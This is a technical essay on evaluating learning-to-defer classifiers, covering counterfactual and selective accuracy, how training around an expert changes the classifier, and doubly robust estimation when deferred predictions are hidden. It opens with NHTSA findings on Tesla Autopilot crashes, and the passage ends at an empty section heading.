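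The regulator's report supports only the part about timing. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. This average does not establish that Autopilot disengaged in all 16 crashes. NHTSA did not accuse Tesla of disengaging it to improve the statistics, and treated the crashes as involving Autopilot. Its main concern was whether the design weakened the driver's supervision. Where video was available, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds. In the 11 crashes with suitable data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although all had their hands on the wheel.

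The claim about inflated metrics depends on how Tesla counts crashes. Tesla says it includes any crash in which Autopilot was deactivated within five seconds before impact, and InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021* quotes the same rule from the company's explanation of its figures. If Tesla follows this rule, a crash would stay on Autopilot's record even if Autopilot switched off one second before impact, so Choe and colleagues' reading looks wrong for Tesla's published statistics.

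Those statistics have other weaknesses. NHTSA found that Tesla largely receives data only for crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, but only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Koopman describes the same five-second window in figures for Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. He has many other objections to the report, including that it overstates a comparison figure.

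The regulator's reporting rule has a wider window. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report a serious crash if the driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A crash counts as serious if someone dies or needs hospital treatment, an airbag deploys, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. The previous version of the order had the same window, and NHTSA asks to continue the reporting with it in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. If such a crash happened ten seconds after a handover, Tesla's statistics would omit it, but the company would still have to report it to NHTSA.

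NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes and found 467 relevant to their concerns. They concluded that Autopilot's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for how much the software was allowed to do, and that this mismatch led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to improve the warnings and controls. The agency opened another investigation the day it closed this one, because some cars had crashed after receiving the fix and its preliminary tests had raised concerns (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

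In 111 of the 467 crashes, the driver appears to have caused the handover by accidentally switching off the automatic steering, for example by turning the wheel too hard. NHTSA analysed 55 of these crashes in detail and found that 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. So a handover just before a crash doesn't by itself show that a vendor is avoiding blame.

The example also fits the counterfactual score less well than Choe and colleagues suggest. An Autopilot driver is supposed to supervise at all times, whereas the expert in learning to defer receives only selected cases. If the software drives towards a parked fire engine and disengages one second before impact, it makes more sense to count the crash against the software, as a time window does, than to estimate what the software would have done in that second. A score for the car and driver together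 would count the crash regardless of who was in control at the end.

The counterfactual score is more useful against a vendor who advertises only selective accuracy. If classifier A deferred exactly the ten cases in every hundred that it gets wrong, its selective score would be 1.00 and its counterfactual score 0.90. But a good rejector is meant to defer cases the classifier would get wrong, so a large gap between the two scores is not evidence of bad faith either. The vendor misleads customers only by presenting the 1.00 as the classifier's accuracy on all cases. (Black-box evaluators would also need a way to see some of the withheld answers, and Choe and colleagues propose that regulators require vendors to reveal a small share of them.)

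### If only the final answers matter

Madras and colleagues take the opposite approach. They point out that a model that gives a judge risk scores may be the best available when considered alone, but its real effect comes through the judge's decisions. They conclude that when a model is part of a larger pipeline, designers should "train and evaluate the performance of the pipeline" with the model in it.

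A third classifier, C, illustrates their argument. Out of 100 cases, C answers 60 and gets them all right. It defers the other 40, of which it would have classified only 16 correctly. Its counterfactual score is therefore 0.76, 14 points lower than A's. If the expert is right on 36 of the 40 cases that each classifier defers, C's system scores 0.96 and A's 0.94. If the expert always answers, the hospital should choose C despite its lower counterfactual score, because the 24 mistakes C would have made never affect a patient.

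Choe and colleagues accept that the choice of score depends on its use. The older score from Condessa and colleagues, which ranked B above A, gives credit for wrong hidden predictions on the grounds that a classifier should not abstain when it would have been right. That is a reasonable way to check for needless deferrals if nobody will ever use the hidden predictions.

Judging only the pipeline has a weakness, because its score applies to a particular expert. Madras and colleagues partly anticipate this and suggest training on the decisions of many people. Research has found common patterns in how people decide, so a model trained on some people's decisions might work with others. That could help if a new radiologist tends to misread the same scans as the old one, but it doesn't help on a night when no radiologist is on duty. Their objection is to focusing "solely" on the model, so it doesn't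 rule out reporting both scores.

The earlier formula shows how reliable the expert has to be for C to remain the better choice. If the expert fails to answer a share u of the deferred cases at random, A's system scores 0.94 − 0.04u and C's scores 0.96 − 0.20u. The two are equal at u = 0.125, so C is better only if the expert answers more than seven in eight of the deferred cases.

Madras and colleagues are therefore right about an organisation that has settled on its expert and rejector, can count on the expert to answer nearly every deferred case, and cares only about the final decisions. The counterfactual score is needed if someone will act on the withheld answers or wants to know how good the classifier itself is. A buyer whose expert differs from the vendor's also needs it, because the vendor's system score partly reflects the vendor's expert. But that buyer should still test the classifier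 with their own expert before choosing, since C makes the better system despite its lower counterfactual score.

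## Does a classifier trained around its expert still have a score of its own?

Choe and colleagues describe the counterfactual score as independent of the expert even when the classifier is adaptive, meaning it learned from the expert's decisions. This is true once training is over, since replacing the radiologist doesn't change the classifier's labels. But the radiologist's past readings may have shaped the classifier during training. If so, training with a different radiologist would have produced a different classifier with a different score.

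The claim holds without qualification for staged systems, because their classifier is trained without the expert's answers. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, plot the accuracy of such systems against the share of cases they defer. Each curve starts at the counterfactual score, because the classifier answers everything at 0% deferral, and ends at the expert's accuracy at 100%. A different expert would change the rest of the curve but not its starting point.

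In joint training, the expert's answers are part of the loss. Under the ideal conditions of Mozannar and Sontag's proof, with unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, the classifier still predicts the most probable label for every input.

The system loss alone doesn't guarantee that the classifier has a score of its own, because the classifier's label for a deferred case has no effect on that loss. The formulation in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) leaves this label unspecified, and the paper uses a dummy value of 1 for it. A counterfactual score calculated from those dummy values would not measure what the classifier had learned. Mozannar and Sontag's substitute loss avoids the problem because it has a term for the true label of every training case, including cases the system will defer.

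### Two groups and one straight line

Real classifiers have limited capacity. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the consequences with two groups of cases and two possible labels. In the smaller group, a straight line separates the labels about as well as any boundary could. The larger group has two clusters. One needs a complicated curved boundary, and in the other the labels overlap so much that nobody could separate them from the input alone. The expert labels the whole larger group correctly, partly by using information the classifier doesn't have.

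Suppose the classifier and the rejector can each draw only one straight line. A classifier trained on both groups fits a compromise line that probably separates neither group well. The system would do better if the classifier fit the smaller group and the rejector used its line to send the larger group to the expert.

In an invented example, 40 of every 100 cases are in the small group and 60 are in the large one. The first expert is always right on the large group and guesses on the small one, and the reverse is true of the second. In each case, the rejector defers the group that its expert always gets right.

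| How the classifier was trained | Right in small group | Right in large group | ψ | σ, first expert | σ, second expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 30 of 40 | 42 of 60 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Around the first expert | 38 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Around the second expert | 20 of 40 | 45 of 60 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Choe and colleagues are right in the sense that replacing the expert after training changes the system score but not ψ. However, training with a different expert produces a different classifier, with a different ψ. Both classifiers trained around an expert have lower counterfactual scores than the one trained alone, yet each makes the best system with its own expert and the worst with the other. If a hospital bought the classifier trained around the first expert and then hired the second, its system would score 0.70, compared with 0.82 for the classifier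 trained alone.

### Ignoring what the expert already knows

Mozannar and Sontag's loss has an optional weight, α, that controls how much the classifier specialises. If the network's outputs are positive and add up to 1, the loss on one case is

−(α·1{m = y} + 1{m ≠ y})·log(output for y) − 1{m = y}·log(output for "defer").

With α = 1, this is the loss from the first section. Lowering α reduces the weight of the true label on cases the expert got right. With α = 0, those cases train the network only to defer, and it learns labels only from the cases the expert got wrong.

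This can change the forced answer even for an ideal network. Scan B from the first section had a 0.60 probability of pneumonia and a radiologist who was right 85% of the time. That accuracy could come from a radiologist who recognises 95% of the pneumonias on scans like this and clears 70% of the healthy patients, or from one who recognises 75% of the pneumonias and clears every healthy patient. Minimising the loss makes each output proportional to its average weight, so with α = 0 the outputs are as follows.

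| Output | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| pneumonia | 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 |
| no pneumonia | 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 | 0.40 × 0 = 0 |
| defer | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Both systems defer the scan. If an evaluator requires an answer anyway, the classifier trained with the first radiologist's readings predicts "no pneumonia" and is right on 40% of such scans, while the other predicts "pneumonia" and is right on 60%. With α = 1, both would predict "pneumonia". So the ideal classifier is independent of the expert only under the original weighting, and with α = 0 no amount of data or capacity would make it independent.

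Setting α to 0 also makes the system defer cases it shouldn't. The label outputs then add up to the expert's chance of being wrong, so the system defers to any expert who is right at least half the time. It would defer scan C, which the ideal rule leaves to the classifier.

Mozannar and Sontag nevertheless found a setting in which α = 0 worked well. They ran 200 trials on simulated data, each with 1,000 cases for training and 1,000 for testing. Each trial had two groups of random relative size, with ten features drawn from normal distributions with random means and variances. The expert used the best possible rule for one group. The classifier and the rejector were both linear.

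Mozannar and Sontag tried α at 0, 0.5 and 1 and reported the best, which was 0. This setting produced the gain over staged training mentioned in the first section, which averaged 6.39 points with a 95% interval of 3.71 to 9.06. With the other values, the joint method only matched the staged one, so the improvement here came from ignoring the cases the expert got right, not from joint training by itself. They explain that with any other α the model is still trained to fit every label, and a linear model isn't flexible enough to do that and also adapt to the expert.

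They also built a comparison system that was given each case's group and trained its classifier only on the group the expert didn't specialise in. The α = 0 method did about as well (0.22 points better, with an interval of −1.71 to 2.15), which is good evidence that it had learned the intended division of labour. They don't report how accurate these classifiers would have been on every case, so we don't know how much counterfactual accuracy was lost in gaining the 6.39 points.

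### Larger models have less to gain

Charusaie and colleagues asked how much a system can lose by training its classifier without regard to the expert. Their answer uses the VC dimension, a measure of a model's flexibility. It is the largest number of cases that a type of model can sort into two classes in every possible way. A linear classifier with ten features has a VC dimension of 11.

They proved that for any type of classifier with VC dimension v, there is some combination of data and expert for which staged training gives a system accuracy at least 1/(v + 1) lower than joint training does. That is 1/12, or about eight percentage points, for the linear classifier with ten features, and about a tenth of a point for a classifier with v = 1,000. They also proved that, for suitably chosen types of model, the gap is at most the rejector's VC dimension divided by the classifier's. Both bounds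 shrink as the classifier becomes more flexible. The bounds describe the worst case, with unlimited data and perfect training, so they don't predict the gap in any particular hospital.

Charusaie and colleagues then trained networks of increasing size to sort photographs into ten classes, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the others. The advantage of joint training shrank as the classifier grew. When the expert had labelled only a small share of the photographs, staged training was better, because its classifier could learn from every photograph with a true label, not only those the expert had also labelled.

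The theorem compares system scores, so it doesn't limit how far a classifier's own score can fall. But it implies that giving up a very flexible classifier's accuracy on the expert's cases does little to improve the system score. If a large network does much worse after training with an expert than the same network trained alone, specialisation is unlikely to justify the drop.

### Weak specialists in a stronger team

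Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, built a better team from models that were weaker on their own. In their setting the AI advises and a person always makes the final decision, so it isn't strictly learning to defer. The simulated person ignores the advice when confident. When unsure, the person is more likely to follow an AI that usually agrees with them on the cases they are confident about.

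One specialist was trained to agree with the person on cases where the person is confident, and another was trained to be right where the person is unsure. The ensemble shows the advice of whichever specialist is more confident. The task was to sort images of everyday objects and dog breeds, and the person sorted 65.1% of the images correctly without help.

| AI | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the team |
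|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Specialist in agreeing | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Specialist in the person's weak areas | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Ensemble of the two specialists | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The specialist in the person's weak areas is nearly nine points less accurate than the standard model but improves the team by less than one point. This is the same trade as in the two-group example. The ensemble improves the team much more, but as a single classifier it is also the most accurate model in the table, and more accurate than the team it advises, so its gain doesn't show a weak classifier helping a team. A low score for one component is therefore weak evidence about the ensemble's accuracy, and an evaluator has to decide whether "the classifier" is the component or the ensemble before calculating ψ.

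Specialists probably do less well in practice than in this experiment. Amin and colleagues simulated the person's decisions based on a pilot study, and they stopped training the models early, at about human accuracy, to leave the person something to contribute.

### How a price for deferring blurs the labels

The training loss can also reduce a classifier's accuracy by making the correct label harder to learn. This leads to *underfitting*, where the classifier does badly even on its training data. In *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) identified a fixed penalty for consulting the expert as one cause.

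Suppose each deferral adds d to the loss. The loss is then 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer, d for deferring when the expert is right, and 1 + d for deferring when the expert is wrong. Mozannar and Sontag's general recipe weights each output by the highest possible loss minus the loss from choosing that output. The highest possible loss is 1 + d, which gives the following weights.

| Output | Weight if deferring is free | Weight if deferring costs d |
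|---|---|---|
| True label | 1 | 1 + d |
| Each wrong label | 0 | d |
| "Defer", expert right | 1 | 1 |
| "Defer", expert wrong | 0 | 0 |

Once deferring has a price, every wrong label has a positive weight, so training raises the outputs for wrong labels too. The effect is the same as *label smoothing*, a technique that mixes the true label with a little of every other label. (Mozannar and Sontag's original loss uses the highest cost for each individual case, which confines the smoothing to cases the expert gets wrong.)

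Suppose the expert is sure to be wrong about a photograph. With K possible labels, the ideal output for a label with probability p becomes

(p + d)/(1 + K·d).

Suppose the best label has a probability of 0.70 and its rival 0.30, a gap of 0.40. At a price of 0.1, the gap between their outputs shrinks to 0.20 with ten labels and to about 0.04 with 100. The best label is still ahead, so an ideal network would make no additional mistakes. But a network trained on a limited number of photographs can easily put two such close outputs in the wrong order.

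Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, showed that the problem affects a whole family of losses. If the expert is right with probability q, the gap is divided by

1 + (1 − d)·q + K·d·(1 − q).

The last term grows with the number of labels unless deferring carries no penalty or the expert is perfect. The supplementary material for *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* likewise finds no such underfitting in those two cases.

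Narasimhan and colleagues tested this with a small network that sorted photographs into 100 classes and could defer to a larger network. As they raised the penalty for deferring, the small network became less accurate, even on its training images. Specialisation can't explain this drop, because a higher penalty should make the classifier keep more cases, so it needs to be good at more of them.

They propose either training the classifier as if deferring were free and counting the price only when deciding whom to ask, or training a separate rejector on top of the frozen classifier. Either way, changing the price no longer affects the classifier's own score. Liu and colleagues (2024) instead changed the loss so that the additional weight goes only to the label the network currently ranks highest. This keeps training in one stage, and the gap no longer shrinks as the number of labels grows.

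### Why several experts make it worse

With more than one expert, the same kind of blurring occurs even if deferring is free. The usual extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss has a "defer" output for each expert, and every training case raises the output for the true label and the output for each expert who was right. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, show that the ideal output for a label with probability p is then

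p/(1 + A),

where A is the sum of the experts' chances of being right. A single expert can at most halve the gap between two labels. With 20 experts who are each right 80% of the time, A is 16 and the gap is 17 times smaller.

Their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, used simulated experts in different breeds of dog. An ideal system can't get worse when it gains an expert, because it can ignore the new one. But with this loss, the system's error rose from 42.7% with four experts to 48.0% with 20. With a related loss, which treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question, the error rose from 45.8% to 66.6%.

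For each training case, their correction credits only the expert the network currently ranks highest among those who were right. This replaces A with the probability that at least one expert is right, which can't exceed 1. With the correction, the error with 20 experts was 41.3% for the first loss and about 42% for the second. On MiceBone, a dataset with real human experts, the correction lowered the first loss's error with eight experts from 16.72% to 13.35%. These errors are for the whole system, but graphs in the paper also show that as experts are added, the classifier's own accuracy falls under the older losses and holds steady under the new one.

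*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* objects that crediting one expert lowers the scores of the other experts who were right, so a rare specialist may never get cases. Its "decoupled" loss trains the label outputs separately from its estimates of the experts, so the experts' answers have no direct effect on the label outputs.

The paper compares several methods with a network of the same design trained without experts. The table shows the results for photographs in ten classes with simulated experts.

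| Training method | ψ, 8 experts | ψ, 32 experts | σ, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.910 | 0.908 | 0.908 |
| Decoupled | 0.909 | 0.908 | 0.919 |
| One "defer" output per expert | 0.902 | 0.872 | 0.712 |
| Only one correct expert credited | 0.888 | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| Separate yes-or-no questions | 0.875 | 0.844 | 0.880 |

The additional experts were redundant, so they gave the classifier nothing new to specialise around. The three-point fall under the loss with one "defer" output per expert is therefore a training fault. Crediting only one expert limits the fall to less than a point, but that classifier starts lower and never matches the one trained alone. This result is weaker than one would expect from Liu and colleagues' own experiments.

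Underfitting also explains only part of the drop in the systems' scores. With 32 experts, the system with one "defer" output per expert scores 16 points below its own classifier because it still defers too many photographs, as it did with eight experts.

The decoupled method keeps the classifier's accuracy within about a tenth of a percentage point of that of a classifier trained alone. When the researchers varied the penalty for consulting an expert, the share of cases the classifier kept rose from 77.4% to 93.6%, while its own accuracy stayed between 91.5% and 92.0%. The experts can still influence the classifier through the network layers that the two sets of outputs share. Using entirely separate networks removes that influence, and Choe and colleagues' claim then holds for the training as well as for the finished classifier. The drawback is that the classifier can no longer specialise,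 which matters most for small models.

### Reading a low counterfactual score

A low ψ could mean that the task is hard, that the classifier has specialised or that its training went wrong. Training a second classifier of the same design on the same data, but without the expert, helps to tell these apart. If the second classifier scores just as low, the expert isn't the cause of the low score.

If it scores higher, the next step is to see which cases account for the difference. Write ψ₀ for the score of the classifier trained alone, and a₀ and b₀ for its mean scores on the cases that the original system answers and defers. Then

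ψ − ψ₀ = c·(a − a₀) + (1 − c)·(b − b₀).

In the two-group example, the classifier trained around the first expert is right on 95% of the cases it answers, compared with 75% for the one trained alone. On the deferred cases it is right on 50%, compared with 70%. The difference in ψ is 0.4 × 0.20 − 0.6 × 0.20 = −0.04. Lower accuracy on the deferred cases is expected of a specialist, since the expert handles them. With the same rejector and expert, only the first term affects the system score, so specialising raised that score by 0.08.

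If a is also lower than a₀, the classifier has become worse at its own task, and specialisation does not justify the loss. If a is unchanged and b has fallen, the system loses nothing as long as the expert answers, but its fallback is worse and nothing has improved to make up for it.

The expert's score on the deferred cases needs checking too. An underfitted classifier may defer more often only because it has become less confident, and its losses would then fall on deferred cases, just as a specialist's do. On MiceBone, going from two experts to eight under the uncorrected loss reduced the share of cases the classifier kept from 61% to 44%, while the system's error increased. If the classifier trained alone would have beaten the expert on the deferred cases (b₀ greater than e), those cases should not have gone to the expert. And if the whole system scores below ψ₀, as three of the systems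 in the last table do, an ordinary classifier without experts would have been better.

A classifier trained with experts can also do better than one trained alone. On a dataset of forest types, with five other models as the experts, the decoupled classifier was right on 94.1% of cases and the one trained alone on 92.9%. Learning to predict which experts would be right may have helped the shared layers pick out useful features. The system as a whole was right on 93.4%, less than the decoupled classifier without deferral, so the experts helped more in training than in answering cases.

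Confirming a small difference takes several training runs, because the scores of two networks of the same design can differ by a few tenths of a point by chance. The comparison also requires the hidden predictions and enough knowledge of the classifier's design and training data to build the second classifier. A hospital that bought the system usually has none of these.

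## How can the score be estimated when the deferred predictions are hidden?

An evaluator who can run the classifier on every labelled case can ignore the rejector and estimate ψ as the classifier's average score across all the cases. If the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 scans correctly, the estimate is 0.90, with a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points. To compare two classifiers, the evaluator runs both on the same scans and averages the difference between their scores.

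In black-box evaluation, the classifier's predictions on the deferred cases are missing, and averaging its scores on the other cases gives the selective score rather than ψ. The worst-case bounds assume nothing about the missing predictions, so they are often too wide to be useful. Choe and colleagues get a single estimate by treating the deferred predictions as missing data, a problem statisticians have studied since the 1970s. Pollsters face a similar problem when few young people answer their calls. They can give more weight to the young people who do answer, but this works only if at least some answer and if those who do resemble those who don't. Estimating ψ requires much the same two conditions.

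### Missing at random, and positivity

The predictions are *missing at random* if, among cases with the same input, deferral tells us nothing more about the classifier's score. In symbols,

S ⊥ R | X,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Despite the name, the rejector doesn't have to defer at random. It can send most of the blurry scans to the radiologist, as long as the blur is visible in the input.

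Choe and colleagues prove that this condition holds whenever the test cases are independent of the training data. The trained classifier always gives the same label for a given scan, so its score on that scan depends only on the true label. The rejector decides using only the scan and perhaps a random draw, without access to the true label, so its decision contains no information about the score beyond what is in the scan.

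If the vendor trained the system on the test cases, the rejector's decisions could depend on their true labels, and the condition could fail. An outside evaluator often can't find out which data a vendor used, especially for large models trained on public datasets. Choe and colleagues therefore recommend test data that isn't public, such as a hospital's own patient records.

*Positivity* means that the classifier answers every kind of case at least some of the time. Formally, there is some ε > 0 such that π(x) ≤ 1 − ε for every input x. With ε = 0.2, the classifier answers at least a fifth of each kind of case. If it never answers scans that show a pacemaker, there is no record of its accuracy on them.

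Together, the two conditions make ψ calculable from data the evaluator can see. Let μ₀(x) = E[S | R = 0, X = x], the classifier's mean score on the cases with input x that it answers. Then

ψ = E[S] = E[ E[S | X] ] = E[ E[S | X, R = 0] ] = E[ μ₀(X) ].

The inner average is the mean score for one input, and the outer average runs over all inputs. Missing at random lets us restrict the inner average to answered cases, and positivity ensures there are answered cases to average. The last expression still averages over every input, including those of deferred cases, but uses scores only from answered cases.

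### Three estimators

In the earlier example, classifier A answered all 50 cases on the left and only ten of the 50 on the right, so its deferral probability was 0 on the left and 0.8 on the right. All 50 of its answers on the left were correct, as were eight of the ten on the right. An evaluator who sees only these 60 answers can recover the classifier's counterfactual score of 0.90 in three ways. In the formulas below, a hat marks an estimate and the sum runs over all n cases.

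The *regression plug-in* predicts a score for every case and averages the predictions:

(1/n) Σ μ̂₀(xᵢ).

The evaluator learns from the answered cases that A scores 1.0 on the left and 0.8 on the right. Each side has 50 of the 100 cases, so A's estimated score on all of them is (50 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8)/100 = 0.90.

*Inverse probability weighting* uses only the answered cases and divides each score by the probability that the classifier would answer such a case:

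(1/n) Σ (1 − Rᵢ)·Sᵢ / (1 − π̂(xᵢ)).

A answers one in five of the cases on the right, so each of those answers counts five times. The estimate is (50 × 1 + 8 × 5)/100 = 0.90.

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the regression's predictions and uses the weighted answers to correct them:

(1/n) Σ [ μ̂₀(xᵢ) + (1 − Rᵢ)/(1 − π̂(xᵢ)) · (Sᵢ − μ̂₀(xᵢ)) ].

On the right, eight answers score 0.2 more than predicted and two score 0.8 less. These differences cancel out, so the estimate is again 0.90.

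The three estimators agree here because the evaluator has learned both μ₀ and π exactly. Suppose instead that the regression predicts a score of 0.90 on the right, or that the evaluator estimates the deferral probability there as 0.75, which lowers the weight from five to four.

| Mistake on the right half | Plug-in | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Predicted score too high | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
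| Deferral probability too low | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

When only the predicted score is wrong, the doubly robust estimator starts with 95 correct answers in 100. The regression predicted nine correct answers among the ten on record, but A got only eight, so the estimator multiplies the shortfall of one by a weight of five and subtracts the result. This leaves 90 correct answers, an estimate of 0.90. If the weight is also wrong, at four instead of five, the estimate is 0.91.

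The doubly robust estimator has an average error, or bias, of

E[ (π̂(X) − π(X))·(μ₀(X) − μ̂₀(X)) / (1 − π̂(X)) ].

Because this multiplies the two mistakes, the bias is zero if either one is zero, and small if both are small. In the last row of the table, the bias is (−0.05) × (−0.10)/0.25 = 0.02 on the right half, or 0.01 over all cases. Because of the division by 1 − π̂, the same mistakes cause a larger bias where the classifier rarely answers.

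Because the two errors are multiplied, the estimator can also work when the estimates of μ₀ and π improve slowly. Flexible methods such as neural networks may need a lot of data to estimate them well. If each error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), having 16 times as many cases halves each error and cuts their product to a quarter, the same reduction as for ordinary sampling error. If both errors shrink slightly faster than this, the bias eventually becomes negligible compared with the sampling error, and the usual formula for a 95% interval works. With either of the simpler estimators, a slowly shrinking error in a single estimate biases the result directly.

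Evaluators shouldn't learn μ₀ and π from the same cases they then apply them to, because a flexible model can fit accidental features of the cases it learns from. Choe and colleagues use *cross-fitting*, which splits the data into parts, evaluates each part with models learned from the others, and averages the results. Their standard interval assumes a test of fixed size. An evaluator who checks the results every week and stops once they look decisive needs a wider interval that allows for repeated checking, which the paper also provides.

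The estimate of ψ gives the hidden score, b = (ψ − c·a)/(1 − c). Dividing by 1 − c, the share of deferred cases, magnifies any error in that estimate. If the classifier defers only 5% of cases, an error of 0.01 in ψ becomes an error of 0.20 in b.

### Tests with a known answer

Choe and colleagues tested the estimators on the two simulated classifiers whose counterfactual accuracies were 0.86 and 0.74. Each classifier abstained with probability 0.8 in a band around its own decision boundary and 0.2 elsewhere. In each of 1,000 runs, they generated 2,000 cases and calculated a 95% interval for the difference between the two counterfactual scores. A valid interval should miss the true difference in about 5% of runs. The table shows how often each estimator's interval missed, with its average width in brackets.

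| How μ₀ and π were learned | Plug-in | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 100% (0.00) | 76% (0.09) | 100% (0.04) |
| Random forest | 64% (0.02) | 14% (0.13) | 5% (0.07) |
| Combination of flexible models | 91% (0.01) | 3% (0.12) | 5% (0.06) |

With either flexible method, the doubly robust intervals contained the true score as often as intended and were about half as wide as those from weighting. The plug-in's intervals were very narrow but usually missed the true score. None of the three estimators worked with linear models, because a linear model can't represent a band in the middle of the square where the classifier mostly abstains. The doubly robust intervals missed every time in that case, more often than the weighting intervals did, so the estimator isn't robust when both of the estimates it relies on are badly wrong.

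One doubly robust interval ran from 0.077 to 0.145, which contains the true difference of 0.116. The worst-case bounds, calculated from the two selective scores and coverages, would run from −0.41 to +0.42, so they wouldn't show which classifier was better. The doubly robust interval is much narrower, but it depends on the two conditions, which the simulation was built to satisfy. When Choe and colleagues reduced ε below 0.2, the intervals began to miss the true difference more than 5% of the time. They expect the safe level of ε to vary by problem.

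They also used the Brier score to compare classifiers on 5,000 photographs in 100 classes (the CIFAR-100 dataset). They had every hidden prediction, so they could check each interval against the actual difference in the test set.

| Comparison | Actual difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same classifier, fixed thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.000 | −0.005 to 0.018 |
| Same classifier, two random abstention rules | 0.000 | −0.014 to 0.008 |
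| Different classifiers, same random abstention rule | −0.029 | −0.051 to −0.028 |

All three intervals include the actual difference, though the last one barely does. Each comparison was run only once, so the table is weak evidence of how often such intervals would miss the actual difference. The test was also easier than a real audit because Choe and colleagues learned μ₀ and π from the internal features of the same network that the classifiers used, whereas a hospital testing a commercial product would have to get its features from somewhere else.

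The comparison with fixed thresholds shouldn't have worked, because it violates positivity. A classifier with a threshold of 0.8 never answers an image on which its confidence is 0.7. Choe and colleagues explain that the two versions happened to abstain on similar images and to have similar hidden scores, 0.604 for the stricter version and 0.576 for the other. (The stricter version must abstain whenever the other does; the paper's footnote has this reversed.) If the regression overestimates the hidden scores of both versions, subtracting one version's estimated overall score from the other's removes most of the error. This wouldn't help in scoring a single classifier or in comparing two classifiers with very different weaknesses.

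### Fixed thresholds

As Palomba and colleagues describe, most learning-to-defer methods calculate a reject score for each case and defer every case above a fixed cut-off. Designers choose the cut-off to reach a target coverage or to maximise accuracy on a separate set of cases. Either way, π is 0 or 1, so positivity fails for every deferred case.

Suppose A deferred all 50 cases on the right. The evaluator would see 50 answers, all correct and all from the left. A regression trained on them would probably predict a perfect score on the right too, so the plug-in and the doubly robust estimator would both give 1.00. Weighting would give 0.50, because no answered case represents the right half. These two figures are also the worst-case bounds, and the true score of 0.90 is between them.

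The evaluator could leave out the cases that the system never answers, but would then learn only about the left half. Choe and colleagues also cite research in which random abstention improved performance on unfamiliar data or helped a classifier meet a fairness requirement. That research is about classifiers that abstain, and it gives a hospital little reason to choose at random which scans its radiologist reads.

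### A radiologist who has read the notes

In some hospitals, a radiologist might take a scan away from the software after reading something in the patient's notes. The decision to defer then depends on information that isn't in the software's input, so the argument that the hidden predictions are missing at random no longer applies.

Suppose 100 scans look the same to the software. Half come from patients whose notes mention a complication that makes the software less accurate.

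| | Complication | No complication | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Classifier would be right | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Taken by the radiologist | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Answered by the classifier | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Correct answers among these | 6 | 36 | 42 |

The counterfactual score is 0.75, but the classifier is right on 42 of the 50 scans it answers, or 84%. Because the inputs are identical, the evaluator can't tell that the answered scans are easier, and all three estimators give 0.84. This estimate is too high even though positivity holds, with half of the scans answered. The same problem arises if the rejector uses the notes but the evaluator receives only the scans.

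Courts and banks have long had this problem with human decisions. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, replace the missing-at-random assumption with a limit on how much selected and unselected cases with the same recorded inputs can differ. This gives a range instead of a single estimate. For the scans, a limit of 0.2 on the difference between the classifier's mean scores on deferred and answered cases would put ψ between 0.84 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.74 and 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.94. The range includes the true value because the actual difference, 0.18, is within the limit.

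The evaluator can't determine the limit from the data, so it is sensible to try several. Rambachan and colleagues did this with loan applications to a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored private information suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated how strong the influence of private information would have to be for this difference to disappear. Readers can judge whether an influence of that size is plausible.

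More recent work hasn't removed the need for such an assumption. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only ranges for cases where a judge sees more than the algorithm does, and gets exact answers only by assuming missing at random and positivity. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, tested a doubly robust estimator on simulated data in which an unrecorded variable affected both the outcome and whether anyone observed it. As that variable's influence grew, the estimator and every alternative they tried became more biased. Double robustness protects against learning μ₀ or π badly, but in the example of the 100 scans the answer is wrong even if both are learned perfectly.

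### Cases without a true label

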